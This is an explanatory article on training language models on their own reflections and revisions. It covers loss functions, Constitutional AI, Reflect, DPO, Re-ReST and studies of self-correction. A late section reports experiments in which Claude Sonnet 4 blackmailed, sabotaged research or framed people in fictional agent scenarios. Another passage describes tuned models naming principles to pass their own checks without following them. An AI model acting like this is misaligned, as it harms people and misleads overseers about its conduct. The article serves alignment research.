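# Training Language Models on Their Own Reflections and Revisions: How the Loop Works and How Self-Generated Data Is Filtered

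## From a revision in one conversation to a change in the model

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes probabilities for the next token from the text so far and its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. Developers can have the model criticise its own answer and write a better one, then save those critiques and rewrites and train the same model on them. Repeating this creates a closed loop, in which the trained model produces the outputs used for the next round of training.

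*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example of a revision in one conversation. The first prompt is for code that adds up the numbers from 1 to N, and the model writes a function that adds them one at a time. The second prompt is for feedback on that code, and the same model writes that the code is slow because it uses brute force, and that the formula n(n+1)/2 would be better. In response to a third prompt, it rewrites the function as a single line with the formula. Both versions return the right sum, but the second is much faster when N is large.

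When the conversation ends, the model is unchanged. The critique existed only in the context, the text that the model reads while it computes the next token. A new user who sends the same prompt tomorrow will probably get the slow version again. For that user to get the formula, the model has to generate the critique and the rewrite again. *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a procedure of this kind used 3.7 to 5.0 times as many tokens as a single answer.

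Suppose a developer saves the exchange. She keeps only the prompt followed by the one-line function, leaving out the slow version and the critique, and trains the model to make that function more probable after that prompt. If this works, the next user gets the formula on the first attempt, and the model has to write only one answer. That is the main motive for training on revisions. In *Self-Distillation Zero*, He, Kaur and colleagues (2026) trained a model to revise itself, and it wrote very long answers full of second attempts. Further training moved the benefit of the revisions into the first answer, which cut the length by about half and still raised average accuracy, by 2.7 points for one model and 1.2 for another.

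Training can also make an error persistent. If the critique had recommended n(n−1)/2, only one user would have received the wrong function. After training on that revision, the model could repeat the error for every later user and in the next batch of training data.

### The loop and its notation

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | the prompt |
| y₀ | the first answer |
| c | the reflection: text in which the model assesses y₀ |
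| y₁ | the revision: a new answer written after seeing y₀ and, usually, c |
| A | the filter decision: 1 to keep the example, 0 to discard it |
| θₖ | the model's weights at the start of round k |

The expression p(y | x; θ) stands for the probability that a model with weights θ writes y after reading x. One round of the loop has five steps.

1. Generate: the model with weights θₖ reads x and samples a first answer y₀ from p(· | x; θₖ).
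2. Reflect: the same model reads x and y₀ and writes a reflection c.
3. Revise: the model reads x, y₀ and c and samples a revision y₁ from p(· | x, y₀, c; θₖ).
4. Filter: a rule sets A to 1 or 0 for each record (x, y₀, c, y₁).
5. Train: the developer fine-tunes the model on the records with A = 1. The result is θₖ₊₁, and the next round starts from step 1.

Only step 5 changes the model's weights. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey by Yang, Xerri and colleagues, uses the term "inference refinement" for improvement that stops before this step. The model acts as generator in step 1 and reviser in step 3.

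The filtering in step 4 is important. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) describes a model's behaviour in use as a source of new training data, but only if people or machines adequately validate and filter it. For the summing function, a filter could run both versions and compare their results and running times. A filter that uses a mechanical test like this, or compares the output with a reference answer, is called a checker. Where no test exists, as with most advice or essays, developers often use a judge, which is a model that assesses the answer without seeing a reference.

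### Information in the context and information in the weights

The critique can influence an answer in two ways, which are not equivalent. It can be part of the context, as c is in p(· | x, y₀, c; θₖ), or training can incorporate its effect into the parameters θₖ₊₁.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same facts either in its context or through fine-tuning. One dataset describes invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For one group of celebrities, the name always comes before the description. The test reverses this order by giving the model a description and four names to choose from. With the whole dataset in its context, the model scored close to the maximum. After fine-tuning on the same sentences, it scored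 close to zero, which is worse than guessing, because it kept choosing other celebrities whose names it had been trained to predict.

To address this, the researchers had a model read the training documents in context and write out what followed from them, including rephrasings, reversals and links between documents. They then added this text to the fine-tuning data. On the celebrity test, fine-tuning on the expanded data did about as well as reading the facts in context, and it often did better on a richer set of invented facts about animals and objects. A saved revision is similar training data, because it records an inference the model made with the relevant text in context, which training then stores.

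A developer also should not expect the model to learn much beyond what the saved text spells out. A model that has learned the formula for the sum of 1 to N in this way may still write slow code for the sum of squares. The gap is not always this large. Lampinen and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning did support some reversals when the facts belonged to a larger connected structure, and that neither route helped much with categories that had only one fact in the training data.

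*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) puts the comparison into a formula. It measures the value of a piece of information by the bits it saves the model in predicting answers to new queries, and splits the expected saving into three terms:

saving = information stored about the query + prior repair − decoding loss

Prior repair is a general correction to the model's output probabilities, which even an irrelevant context can supply. Decoding loss is the part of the stored information that the model fails to use. The same equation holds for context and for weights, and it implies that while the text still fits in the context, fine-tuning on it can add at most the decoding loss in context. For GPT-2, a small model from 2019, this limit was at least 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token. Training on a critique therefore has a limited benefit when the critique is already in the context, and most of the gain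 has to come from conversations where it is absent.

### What the training step rewards

Step 5 needs a loss, a number that training tries to make small. Three losses cover most of the work on self-generated revisions.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) treats the revision as the text to imitate:

SFT loss = −A · log p(y₁ | x; θ)

averaged over all records. It rewards the model for giving the saved revision more probability straight after the prompt. A discarded record has A = 0 and contributes nothing. If the model gave the one-line function a probability of 0.10 before training and 0.40 after (toy numbers), the loss on that record falls from 2.30 to 0.92. The first answer y₀ does not appear in the formula, so nothing in this loss marks the slow version as worse.

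Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), uses both answers. It takes a preference pair, here y₁ as the better answer and y₀ as the worse, and compares the model in training with a frozen reference copy, here θₖ. Write r(y) = log( p(y | x; θ) / p(y | x; θₖ) ) for the change in an answer's log-probability since training began. Then

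DPO loss = −log σ( λ · ( r(y₁) − r(y₀) ) )

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and λ (β in the original paper) sets how strongly training holds the model near the reference. The loss rewards the model for raising the better answer relative to the worse one. At the start both changes are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of y₁ and halves that of y₀, then with λ = 0.1 the loss drops to 0.626. Pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round get more weight in the update, and Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting. One property is easy to miss. Only the difference between the two changes counts, so the loss can fall while y₁ itself becomes less likely, as long as y₀ loses more.

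Token-level distillation gives a finer signal. A student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, at every position in a text. The usual measure of mismatch between two distributions P and Q is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) · log( P(v) / Q(v) )

summed over all tokens v. It is zero when the distributions agree. In self-distillation the teacher is a copy of the student that sees extra information f, such as a critique or an error message:

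distillation loss = Σₜ KL( p(· | x, wₜ; θ) ‖ p(· | x, f, wₜ; θ′) )

Here wₜ is the text before position t, and θ′ are the teacher's weights. The loss trains the student to predict, without f, what the teacher predicts with f. For example, at the start of the summing function's body, the student might give probability 0.7 to the token that opens the slow version and 0.3 to the one that opens the formula, while the teacher, given the critique, gives 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence at that position is 1.03, and it shrinks as the student moves towards the formula. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, stop this loss from updating the teacher, since otherwise the teacher could drift towards the student and ignore f. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to instructions and accumulated experience, so that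 the student no longer needs them in its prompt.

The KL divergence here puts the student first, so the student can concentrate its probability on the teacher's most likely outputs, with some loss of variety. If the teacher came first, the student would have to spread its probability over everything the teacher might produce.

### Offline and on-policy data

The losses do not specify where the text comes from. Offline data is a fixed set that exists before training starts. On-policy data is text sampled from the model being trained. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts anything the current model did not produce as off-policy, including traces from its own earlier versions. Self-generated text is therefore not automatically on-policy. The records of round k come from θₖ, and each update in step 5 moves the weights further from θₖ.

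A second complication is that the reviser wrote the revision y₁ with y₀ and c in view, but the generator is trained to produce it from x alone, which it might almost never do without that training. Such off-policy text is useful partly because it can demonstrate behaviour that the model would not reliably reach unaided.

The drawback appears when the model is in use, because it then continues its own partial text, including any mistakes. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, point out that training on a fixed set never shows the model those partial texts, so an early mistake can lead to text unlike any it was trained on, and the errors build on each other. They had small models write their own outputs and learn from a larger teacher's probabilities on them. The improvement over the starting model was 2.1 times that of the usual distillation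 methods on summarisation, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on arithmetic.

Those experiments use a separate, stronger teacher. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), which aims to shorten a model's reasoning, has a comparison closer to the five-step loop. One version continually resampled its training text from the current model. The other, a batch version, trained for one epoch on a fixed dataset and repeated the procedure seven times, to match 350 steps of the first. The first version cut length quickly and kept its accuracy, while the batch version cut length only modestly and lost a good deal of accuracy. Shortening is a different task from correcting, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but the batch version roughly resembles the loop run in rounds. Fresh data also seems to protect what a model already knows. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports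 that on-policy methods cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

### Where the loop came from

The training half of the loop came first. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, write out its reasoning before each answer. They kept the reasoning whenever the final answer was right, fine-tuned the model on it, and repeated the process. This alone stalls because the model learns nothing from the problems it fails. So for each failed problem, they put the correct answer into the prompt as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and removed the hint from the training example, as if the model had solved the problem unaided. In each round, they generated data with the newest model but restarted training from the original one to avoid overfitting. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the final model scored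 72.5%, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times larger. STaR relies on the answer key and never has the model reflect on what was wrong with its first attempt.

A year later, two papers used reflections without changing the model's weights. Madaan and colleagues had models critique and rewrite their own answers for up to four iterations on seven tasks. Scores rose by about 20 points on average, but by at most 0.2 points in mathematics. For 94% of the maths answers, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good, an early sign that models without special training are poor at correcting themselves.

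In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent that failed a task wrote down a lesson and stored it in a memory, usually of one to three entries, which it read before the next try. With this memory, it completed 130 of 134 simulated household tasks. Stored lessons persist across attempts without changing the model's weights. They need no training and anyone can read or delete them, but a wrong lesson misleads every attempt that loads it.

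Procedures like that of Bell and colleagues connect revision within a conversation to training. Answers are criticised and revised while the model is in use, and each first answer is saved with its revision as data for fine-tuning.

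## Training on revised answers and on preference pairs

A developer who has saved a first answer y₀, a reflection c and a revision y₁ can train on them in two simple ways. She can do supervised fine-tuning on y₁ alone, or use y₁ and y₀ as a preference pair for DPO.

Both methods drop the reflection, so the model gets no practice at writing critiques, and it learns the reasons in c only if they show in the wording of y₁. Fine-tuning also drops y₀ and trains the model equally on every word of y₁, including words copied from y₀. DPO keeps both answers and mainly teaches the difference between them. If y₀ and y₁ open with the same sentences, those sentences have the same probability in both answers and cancel exactly in the loss. Later shared passages mostly cancel too, but not exactly, because the text before them differs. The choice between the methods therefore depends a good deal on how much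 of what the developer wants was already in y₀.

### The first stage of Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained an assistant on its own revisions. They wanted it to decline harmful requests, but they did not want to pay people to label harmful answers. They started with a model that had been trained with human feedback only to be helpful. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended a made-up app called VeryEasyHack. A second prompt told the model to identify ways in which this answer was harmful, unethical or illegal, and it wrote that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may break the law. A third prompt asked for a rewrite without the harmful content, and the new answer advised the user against the hacking. The researchers then paired the original request with the final answer and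 left out the steps in between, so the assistant appears to decline at once in the training example.

That example has the same form as an ordinary exchange, so the model can critique and revise it again. Bai and colleagues did this four times per prompt, each time drawing at random one of the 16 principles that made up the "constitution". The model sometimes wrote a critique where a revision belonged, so they put worked examples of both into the prompt.

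"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" used 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, of which people wrote 42,496 and a model generated the rest. Each prompt had four revisions, giving about 731,000 training targets. To preserve helpfulness, the training data also included two ordinary answers to each of 135,296 everyday requests. The paper then fine-tuned a pretrained model that had no assistant training, instead of the helpful model that had written the revisions.

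The first revision almost always removed most of the harm. To measure the later revisions, Bai and colleagues used a preference model, which learns from people's choices to predict which answers they would prefer. Its harmlessness scores rose with each of the four revisions, while scores for helpfulness alone fell. The researchers warn against relying too much on the later gains, since high scores are less reliable. Using more principles did not raise the harmlessness scores, although the researchers expected it to make the revisions more varied.

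The researchers also asked models to revise their answers directly, to test whether the critique was needed. Small models produced less harmful revisions when they wrote a critique first, but for large models the difference was barely noticeable. In samples from the largest model, which has 52 billion weights, many critiques were inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful than the first answers. The researchers kept the critiques, partly because they make the model's reasoning easier to inspect. These results are reassuring for a developer who plans to discard the critiques, but less so for one who wants to train on them, because a good revision is weak evidence that the critique before it was sound.

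Crowdworkers compared the resulting models in conversation. The model trained on revisions was less harmful than the helpful-only model, but more harmful than one trained on human labels for harm, and less helpful than either. It then went through a second stage, which used reinforcement learning. The model wrote two new answers to each harmful prompt, and another model picked the less harmful one according to a principle. These choices were used to train a preference model, which supplied the reward. After this stage, the model was less harmful than both the helpful-only model and the one trained on human labels.

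Constitutional AI used revisions as targets for supervised fine-tuning. Its reward data for harmlessness paired new samples from the fine-tuned model with each other and contained no pairs of an answer and its revision. The paper therefore supports fine-tuning on revisions but provides no evidence about preference pairs built from y₀ and y₁. Bell and colleagues, whose method Reflect is discussed below, incorrectly write that Constitutional AI used critique and revision "only for the purpose of reward modeling", though they are right that each critique considered one principle at a time.

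### The same recipe in a smaller model

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated the procedure with Meta's open Llama 3-8B model. Zhang fine-tuned the model on 10,000 revised conversations, used it to generate two new answers per prompt, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick the less harmful one, and ran DPO on 5,000 of the resulting preference pairs. On a set of harmful requests, the share of successful attacks fell from 71% to 42%. The average score on a general conversation test also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46, mostly in the second turn of the conversation.

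Some of the model's answers also failed to end properly. The model would thank the user, offer further help, wish them a great day with a smiley, and then repeat all of this several times. Zhang traced this to the revisions in the fine-tuning data, many of which contained repeated emojis. The critiques focused on harm, so they didn't address the emojis, and fine-tuning trained the model to reproduce them along with the rest of the text.

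Zhang concludes that small models may write revisions too poor to learn from, and that self-improvement appears only with scale. One run is weak evidence for this. Zhang did not retrain on cleaned data or train a larger model on data with the same emojis, so the failure could also have come from dirty training data that a few lines of code would have fixed.

### Reflect

In Reflect, the procedure Bell and colleagues run while a model is in use, one model carries out all three steps.

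1. The model reads the user's prompt together with the whole constitution and writes y₀.
2. It rates y₀ from 1 to 5 on each principle.
3. If the lowest rating is below 3, it writes a critique and then a revision y₁. If not, the user gets y₀.

In one example, a user asks where to buy a gun to protect his family. The first answer explains licensed dealers and local laws. The model gives it a 2 for considering different cultural perspectives, and a 3 or 4 on the other three principles. The 2 triggers a critique, which points out that attitudes to gun ownership vary between communities, and the revision adds a paragraph about this.

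The self-rating determines whether an answer is revised, but not whether the revision is good enough to keep. Bell and colleagues allow steps 2 and 3 to be repeated until every rating passes, but they ran only one cycle in all their experiments, so the model never rated y₁.

Skipping step 3 for good answers saves tokens. With a demanding constitution of twelve principles, writing y₀ took 742 tokens on average and the full procedure took 3,717. With an easier constitution, which the model mostly satisfied already, they took 159 and 591. An adapted version of Self-Refine, which critiques every answer, used 7,277 tokens in one cycle on the demanding constitution and 20,744 when it ran to completion. Bell and colleagues call the results comparable, but 3.5% of ratings showed a violation of a principle when step 3 was skipped for good answers, against 1.8% and 1.4% for the two versions of Self-Refine.

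The researchers took 2,000 prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations and ran Reflect on them with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. They fine-tuned the same model on 1,664 of the revised answers and, separately, trained it with DPO on 1,364 preference pairs. They chose the twelve principles because the model had not been trained to follow them. Under these principles, an answer should, for example, include a historical parallel from outside the West, use gentle humour, and consider the consequences for seven generations. The larger GPT-4.1 then rated answers from 1 to 5 on each principle.

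| Model | Constitution in the prompt? | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | No | 1.68 |
| After DPO | No | 1.70 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | No | 4.60 |
| Untuned, first answer y₀ | Yes | 4.55 |
| Untuned, full Reflect procedure | Yes | 4.65 |

Fine-tuning on fewer than 1,700 examples moved nearly the whole effect of a long prompt into the weights. This is a strong result for supervised fine-tuning but weaker evidence for reflection and revision, because the last two rows of the table are so close. The first answers already scored 4.55 with the constitution in the prompt. Bell and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on those answers without critique or revision, and such a model might have done nearly as well.

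### Why DPO changed so little

The same rows suggest why DPO had almost no effect. DPO trains the model on the difference between the two answers in a pair, and these answers were only about 0.1 points apart on average. The model wrote both with the constitution in view. An answer written without it was, on average, almost 3 points below either.

In one published example, a user asks how to cause psychological harm through online trolling. GPT-4.1-mini's first answer declines, and brings in Buddhist compassion, the African philosophy of Ubuntu, a comparison of the internet to a garden, and the seven generations. The model rates this answer 1 for humour and 2 for stating its confidence. Its revision repeats the first answer almost word for word, but adds a joke about a dinner guest who insists on juggling knives and a paragraph on how certain the claims are. A model fine-tuned on the revision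 learns to produce all of this material. A model trained with DPO on the pair learns to prefer the version with the joke and the confidence statement, but gets little training signal towards mentioning Ubuntu or the garden, because both versions contain them.

There are other possible explanations. Bell and colleagues set the learning-rate multiplier, which scales how far each update moves the weights, to 2 for fine-tuning and 0.1 for DPO. Judging by the batch sizes and number of passes, fine-tuning also made about 1,660 updates and DPO about 680. The multipliers may apply to different default rates, so DPO's steps were not necessarily twenty times smaller. But if DPO barely moved the weights, the model would score about 1.70 whatever the pairs contained. The self-ratings were also too strict, tending to flag violations where GPT-4.1 found none, so some of the "better" answers may not have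 been better than the ones they were paired with.

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave three small open models distinct personalities, such as sarcastic, poetic or loving. Each personality had a constitution of about ten first-person statements. In their DPO pairs, a model that had been given the constitution wrote the preferred answer, and the model in training wrote the other answer without it. To test the result, they had the original model answer a question and the trained model continue when the user said "Tell me more". A classifier then predicted which of eleven personalities had written the continuation. After DPO alone, its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms, was between 0.66 and 0.84 for the three models.

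So DPO can change a model's behaviour a great deal when the constitution separates the two answers. But two other differences confound the comparison with Reflect. A different and stronger model, GLM 4.5 Air, wrote the preferred answers, and the training loss included an extra term that directly rewards those answers, which in effect adds a little supervised fine-tuning.

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) reports a second contrast, in which preference training on pairs improved a model but fine-tuning on rewrites did not. People highlighted passages they disliked in answers from Llama-3.1-8B and said why, and the model rewrote those passages. People then compared answers from the different trained models, and the researchers converted their choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess. The base model was rated 1383, the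 model fine-tuned on the final rewrites 1377, and the model trained on pairs of original and rewrite 1612.

This is the reverse of what Bell and colleagues found, but the same explanation fits both results. Here the model had written the original answer under ordinary conditions, so the pair contained exactly the change that people wanted. The rewrite also kept most of the original text, so fine-tuning on it mostly trained the model to write what it would have written anyway. The dataset had only 277 answers. The preference-trained model started from the fine-tuned one, so the 1612 reflects both steps. The feedback also came from people, who may find faults that a model misses in its own work.

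The shared constitution seems to be a large part of the reason for the 1.70 score, but the training settings could also account for much of it. A developer could easily test this by pairing each of Bell and colleagues' revisions with an answer that the model writes without seeing the constitution, while keeping the DPO settings fixed. If the score stayed near 1.70, the settings would be the more likely cause.

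### Pairs that differ by a single edit

CH-Wang and colleagues also had their model revise one disliked passage at a time, so that each answer produced a chain of versions and any two adjacent versions could form a preference pair. The 277 answers gave 1,303 such pairs. Training on them with ordinary DPO could degenerate catastrophically.

They point to earlier studies in which DPO failed on very similar answers. One cause was "likelihood displacement", in which the better answer can lose probability even as the DPO loss falls. The risk is greater when the answers share nearly all their words, because an update that makes the older version less likely tends to lower the newer version's probability too. As a toy example, suppose training lowers the log-probability of the newer version by 20 and that of the older version by 30. With λ = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.313, although the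 newer version is now almost 500 million times less likely. The lost probability has to go to some other text, and the pair doesn't determine which.

The researchers also suggest that a half-edited answer may be worse than the one before it, because its style or aims are no longer consistent. In that case, some of the pairs label the worse answer as the better one.

For their main results, CH-Wang and colleagues switched to a variant of DPO that also controls how each answer's own probability changes. With this variant, training on single edits reached an Elo rating of 1634, against 1612 for pairs of the original and the final rewrite, but the difference is not statistically significant. When they cut the single-edit pairs to 277, to match the other methods, the rating was 1620. A developer who saves a whole chain of revisions can probably use only the first and last versions and lose little.

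Maiya and colleagues guarded against the same kind of instability from the start by using both the extra term for the preferred answer and a penalty at each token for moving too far from the original model.

### Training on what a model writes about itself

After DPO, Maiya and colleagues added a stage of supervised fine-tuning on data written entirely by the model being trained. The model answered ten prompts a thousand times each, including one that asked for a long Wikipedia-style biography of itself, focusing on its character, beliefs and values. It also held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. This stage is related to the loop because the model is trained on its own statements about itself. But these texts describe a character and do not assess a particular answer, so they are not reflections in the sense of step 2.

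A version of Llama with a nonchalant personality explained that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and listed eight guiding principles. The researchers value such text for details that go beyond the original constitution. In the "Tell me more" test, F1 scores rose from 0.66–0.84 to 0.86–0.95. A judge also found the answers more coherent than those from DPO alone in 75% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model.

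The judge was GLM 4.5 Air, the same model that had written the preferred answers for DPO, and Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that model-based tests may introduce bias and circularity. They did not vary the amount or source of the self-written text, so the gain could come from the self-descriptions, the conversations, or more training on text in the right style. They noticed that the conversations were far more varied than the self-descriptions, and that including the conversations made the trained model's output less repetitive and generally better.

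### Using the tuned model inside Reflect

Bell and colleagues then put the tuned models back into Reflect. They had prepared for this by including the constitution in half of the fine-tuning prompts. But with a tuned model in every role, Reflect could produce worse answers than it did with the ordinary GPT-4.1-mini. They give no figures for the drop.

Bell and colleagues suggest that the tuned models learned the surface features of a good answer. Such a model might mention each principle by name without following it. When it rates its own answer, it finds the names, gives a passing score and skips the revision. Even when it does flag an answer, a nearly right answer may be harder to criticise than a plainly wrong one. Bell and colleagues did not test either explanation. If these explanations are right, training on one round of revisions weakens the step that selects answers for revision in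 the next round, and the answers it misses will be those that only look compliant.

The same weakness may affect the score of 4.60. Bell and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1, their judge, gives higher scores to answers that list the principles. When they compared it with 50 human participants on whether an answer violated one of the twelve principles, its judgements matched people's 81% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other (80%). But agreement can be high across a broad sample even if the judge is often wrong about one kind of answer, and this fine-tuning encourages answers that name their principles.

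The test also used the same twelve principles as the training data, so it shows that the model learned those principles but not whether it became better at following others. Bell and colleagues did not test whether training reduced factual accuracy, which they measured only for the untuned model. Running Reflect on that model left its school mathematics results unchanged and lowered its score on a 500-question sample from a broad knowledge test from 87.6% to 85.8%.

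### When a good test score does not carry over

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where an AI agent could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The model did something of this kind in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. When the researchers changed the data so that the assistant also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with a larger dataset it fell to about 1%.

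However, training on these lookalike scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. It removed the symptom the researchers were measuring but left much of the underlying problem in place. They consider such training risky because it also makes the problem harder to detect.

In another dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. After training on only 3 million tokens of these conversations, Claude did as well on the blackmail and sabotage scenarios as it had after training on about 85 million tokens of lookalike scenarios. It also had the best overall result on an older version of the audit.

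To make this dataset, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write a first answer under instructions that encouraged it to follow Anthropic's constitution. Claude then reviewed the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer. When the researchers trained on the first answers instead, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, roughly 19 times as high as with the rewrites.

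This comparison between a model trained on y₀ and one trained on y₁ is missing for Reflect. It shows that a revision can be far more useful for training than the first answer, even when the model could see guidance while writing both. The two cases differ in what the guidance requires. A model can satisfy a principle like "use gentle humour" on the first attempt by adding a joke, so revision adds little. A first attempt at explaining why one course of action is better than another probably leaves more room for improvement. Kutasov and colleagues also expect that more recent models could write the answer and improve it in a single step.

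### Repairing an agent's failed attempts

None of the methods described so far has an outside test of whether y₁ is better than y₀. Such a test often exists for agents, which act in steps and get results back. *Re-ReST* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used it to recover attempts that other methods discard.

Their agent makes three attempts at each training task. The environment checks every attempt, for example by running unit tests on a program or comparing an answer with the correct one. Successful attempts go straight into the training data. Each failed attempt goes to a second model, the reflector, along with feedback from the environment, such as an error message. The reflector can reason about what went wrong before writing one corrected attempt. The environment checks this too, and only corrections that pass go into the training data. The agent then learns from both sets by supervised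 fine-tuning. The trained agent runs without the reflector, so using it takes no extra computation.

STaR, described earlier, also had the model retry problems it had failed, but it showed the model the correct answer. Re-ReST's reflector instead works from the failed attempt and the environment's response. The final check also makes Re-ReST stricter than Reflect, which can add untested revisions to the training data.

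Dou and colleagues compared this with ordinary self-training, which uses only the successful first attempts. The table gives the percentage of test tasks solved.

| Task and model | Before training | Self-training | With repaired attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that require several Wikipedia lookups, Llama-2-13B | 20.0 | 27.6 | 29.6 |
| The same questions, Llama-3-8B | 30.0 | 34.4 | 36.8 |
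| Simulated household tasks, Llama-2-7B | 8.9 | 37.3 | 51.4 |
| Short Python programs, CodeLlama-13B | 48.6 | 54.5 | 56.4 |

The household tasks show by far the largest benefit because repairs raised the share of training tasks solved from 11.2%, with the agent's own attempts, to 48.0%. On the Python problems, repairs raised that share only from 66.9% to 77.3%. The reflector helps most where the agent rarely succeeds, since self-training then has few successful attempts to learn from. The smaller gains are less certain. On the 500-question question-answering test, an improvement of 2.0 points is ten questions, which could be luck in a single run. Gains for both Llama models and for code make the result more credible.

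Dou and colleagues also tested a simpler way to get more successful attempts, raising the agent's number of tries to six. The agent solved more training questions this way, but still fewer than with the reflector, and its test results levelled off below those of Re-ReST. A repaired attempt seems to be more useful for training than an extra success from repeated tries, possibly because it comes from a problem that the agent could not otherwise solve.

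A failed attempt and its repair can also serve as a preference pair, because here the environment has confirmed that the attempt is wrong and the repair is right. Adding DPO on such pairs raised Llama-2-13B's question-answering score from 29.6% to 31.0% and left its Python score at 56.4%. Most of the benefit had therefore already come from supervised fine-tuning on the repaired attempts.

The method depends on reliable feedback during training, which Dou and colleagues name as its main limitation. Advice about a family quarrel, for example, can't be checked with a unit test. The method also depends on how well the reflector corrects failed attempts, which training can improve. On the Wikipedia questions, the agent's own attempts solved 37.1% of the training set. An untrained reflector raised this to 43.7%, and a reflector trained on pairs of failed and successful attempts at the same question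 raised it to 50.8%.

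## Training the model to revise well

Any loop that trains on revisions, such as Re-ReST, depends on a model that revises well. If revisions are on average no better than first answers, supervised fine-tuning on them teaches the model to write roughly what it already writes. In preference pairs, the revision would be better only about half the time, so the updates would largely cancel out. A checker could still pick out the correct revisions, but it would be simpler to sample more first answers and keep the correct ones.

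A poor reviser can also do harm, because it may spoil answers that were right:

change in accuracy = (share of first answers that are wrong × fix rate) − (share that are right × break rate)

The fix rate is the fraction of wrong answers that the reviser corrects, and the break rate is the fraction of correct answers that it makes wrong. Revision is less likely to help when the generator is more accurate, because there are fewer wrong answers to fix and more correct ones to break. If the generator is right 80% of the time, a break rate of only 5% lowers accuracy by 4 points, and the reviser has to fix 20% of the wrong answers to make up for it.

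### How well untrained models correct themselves

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that their accuracy sometimes fell when they tried.

This conflicted with several earlier studies that had reported success. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed those studies and concluded that no major work had shown models correcting themselves on general tasks with feedback they produced through prompting alone. Some studies had used information that a model would not have in practice. Reflexion, for example, based its feedback on exact matches with the reference answers. Another method skipped revision whenever the first answer was right, so its break rate was zero by design.

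Other studies weakened the first answer. On some tasks, Self-Refine used faulty instructions or examples for the first answer and proper ones for the revision. Kamoi and colleagues make a similar point about work on harmful answers, including Constitutional AI, where the first prompt didn't tell the model to be harmless. The revisions can still serve as training data, but they don't show that a model can find mistakes it had already been told to avoid.

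Kamoi and colleagues concluded in their survey that feedback is the bottleneck. Models can usually improve an answer when someone gives them reliable criticism, but they have trouble producing that criticism themselves, except on tasks where checking is much easier than answering. For example, a model that lists politicians born in New York can check each name separately. Fine-tuning also helped, but many of the methods they reviewed needed more than 100,000 pieces of feedback from people or stronger models. It was still unclear whether a small amount of training data would be enough.

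Later experiments found the same weakness even in models that were told whether their first answer was right. In an experiment by He and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, received this information on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students. Revision raised its accuracy only from 59.6% to 60.7%. With eight attempts per problem, the model solved 76.7% of the problems at least once, so roughly two-fifths of its wrong answers were to problems it could sometimes solve.

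Writing a reflection before trying again doesn't necessarily help a model. *ReflectEvo* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gave models that hadn't been trained to reflect a second attempt at questions they had got wrong, with or without a reflection in between. For the larger of the two Llama models, the reflection lowered the final score on three of four tests. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, the model scored 64.4% without a reflection and 56.8% with one.

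### Keeping the mistake in the training example

Most of the methods in the previous section trained the model to write y₁ directly after the prompt. To train it to revise, the developer must also include the first answer in the context, and can then choose which part of the record to train on.

| Text the model learns to write | What it sees first | Skill it practises |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ | x, y₀ | improving an answer directly |
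| c | x, y₀ | assessing an answer |
| c, y₁ | x, y₀ | assessing an answer, then improving it |
| y₀, c, y₁ | x | answering, then noticing and correcting its own mistakes |

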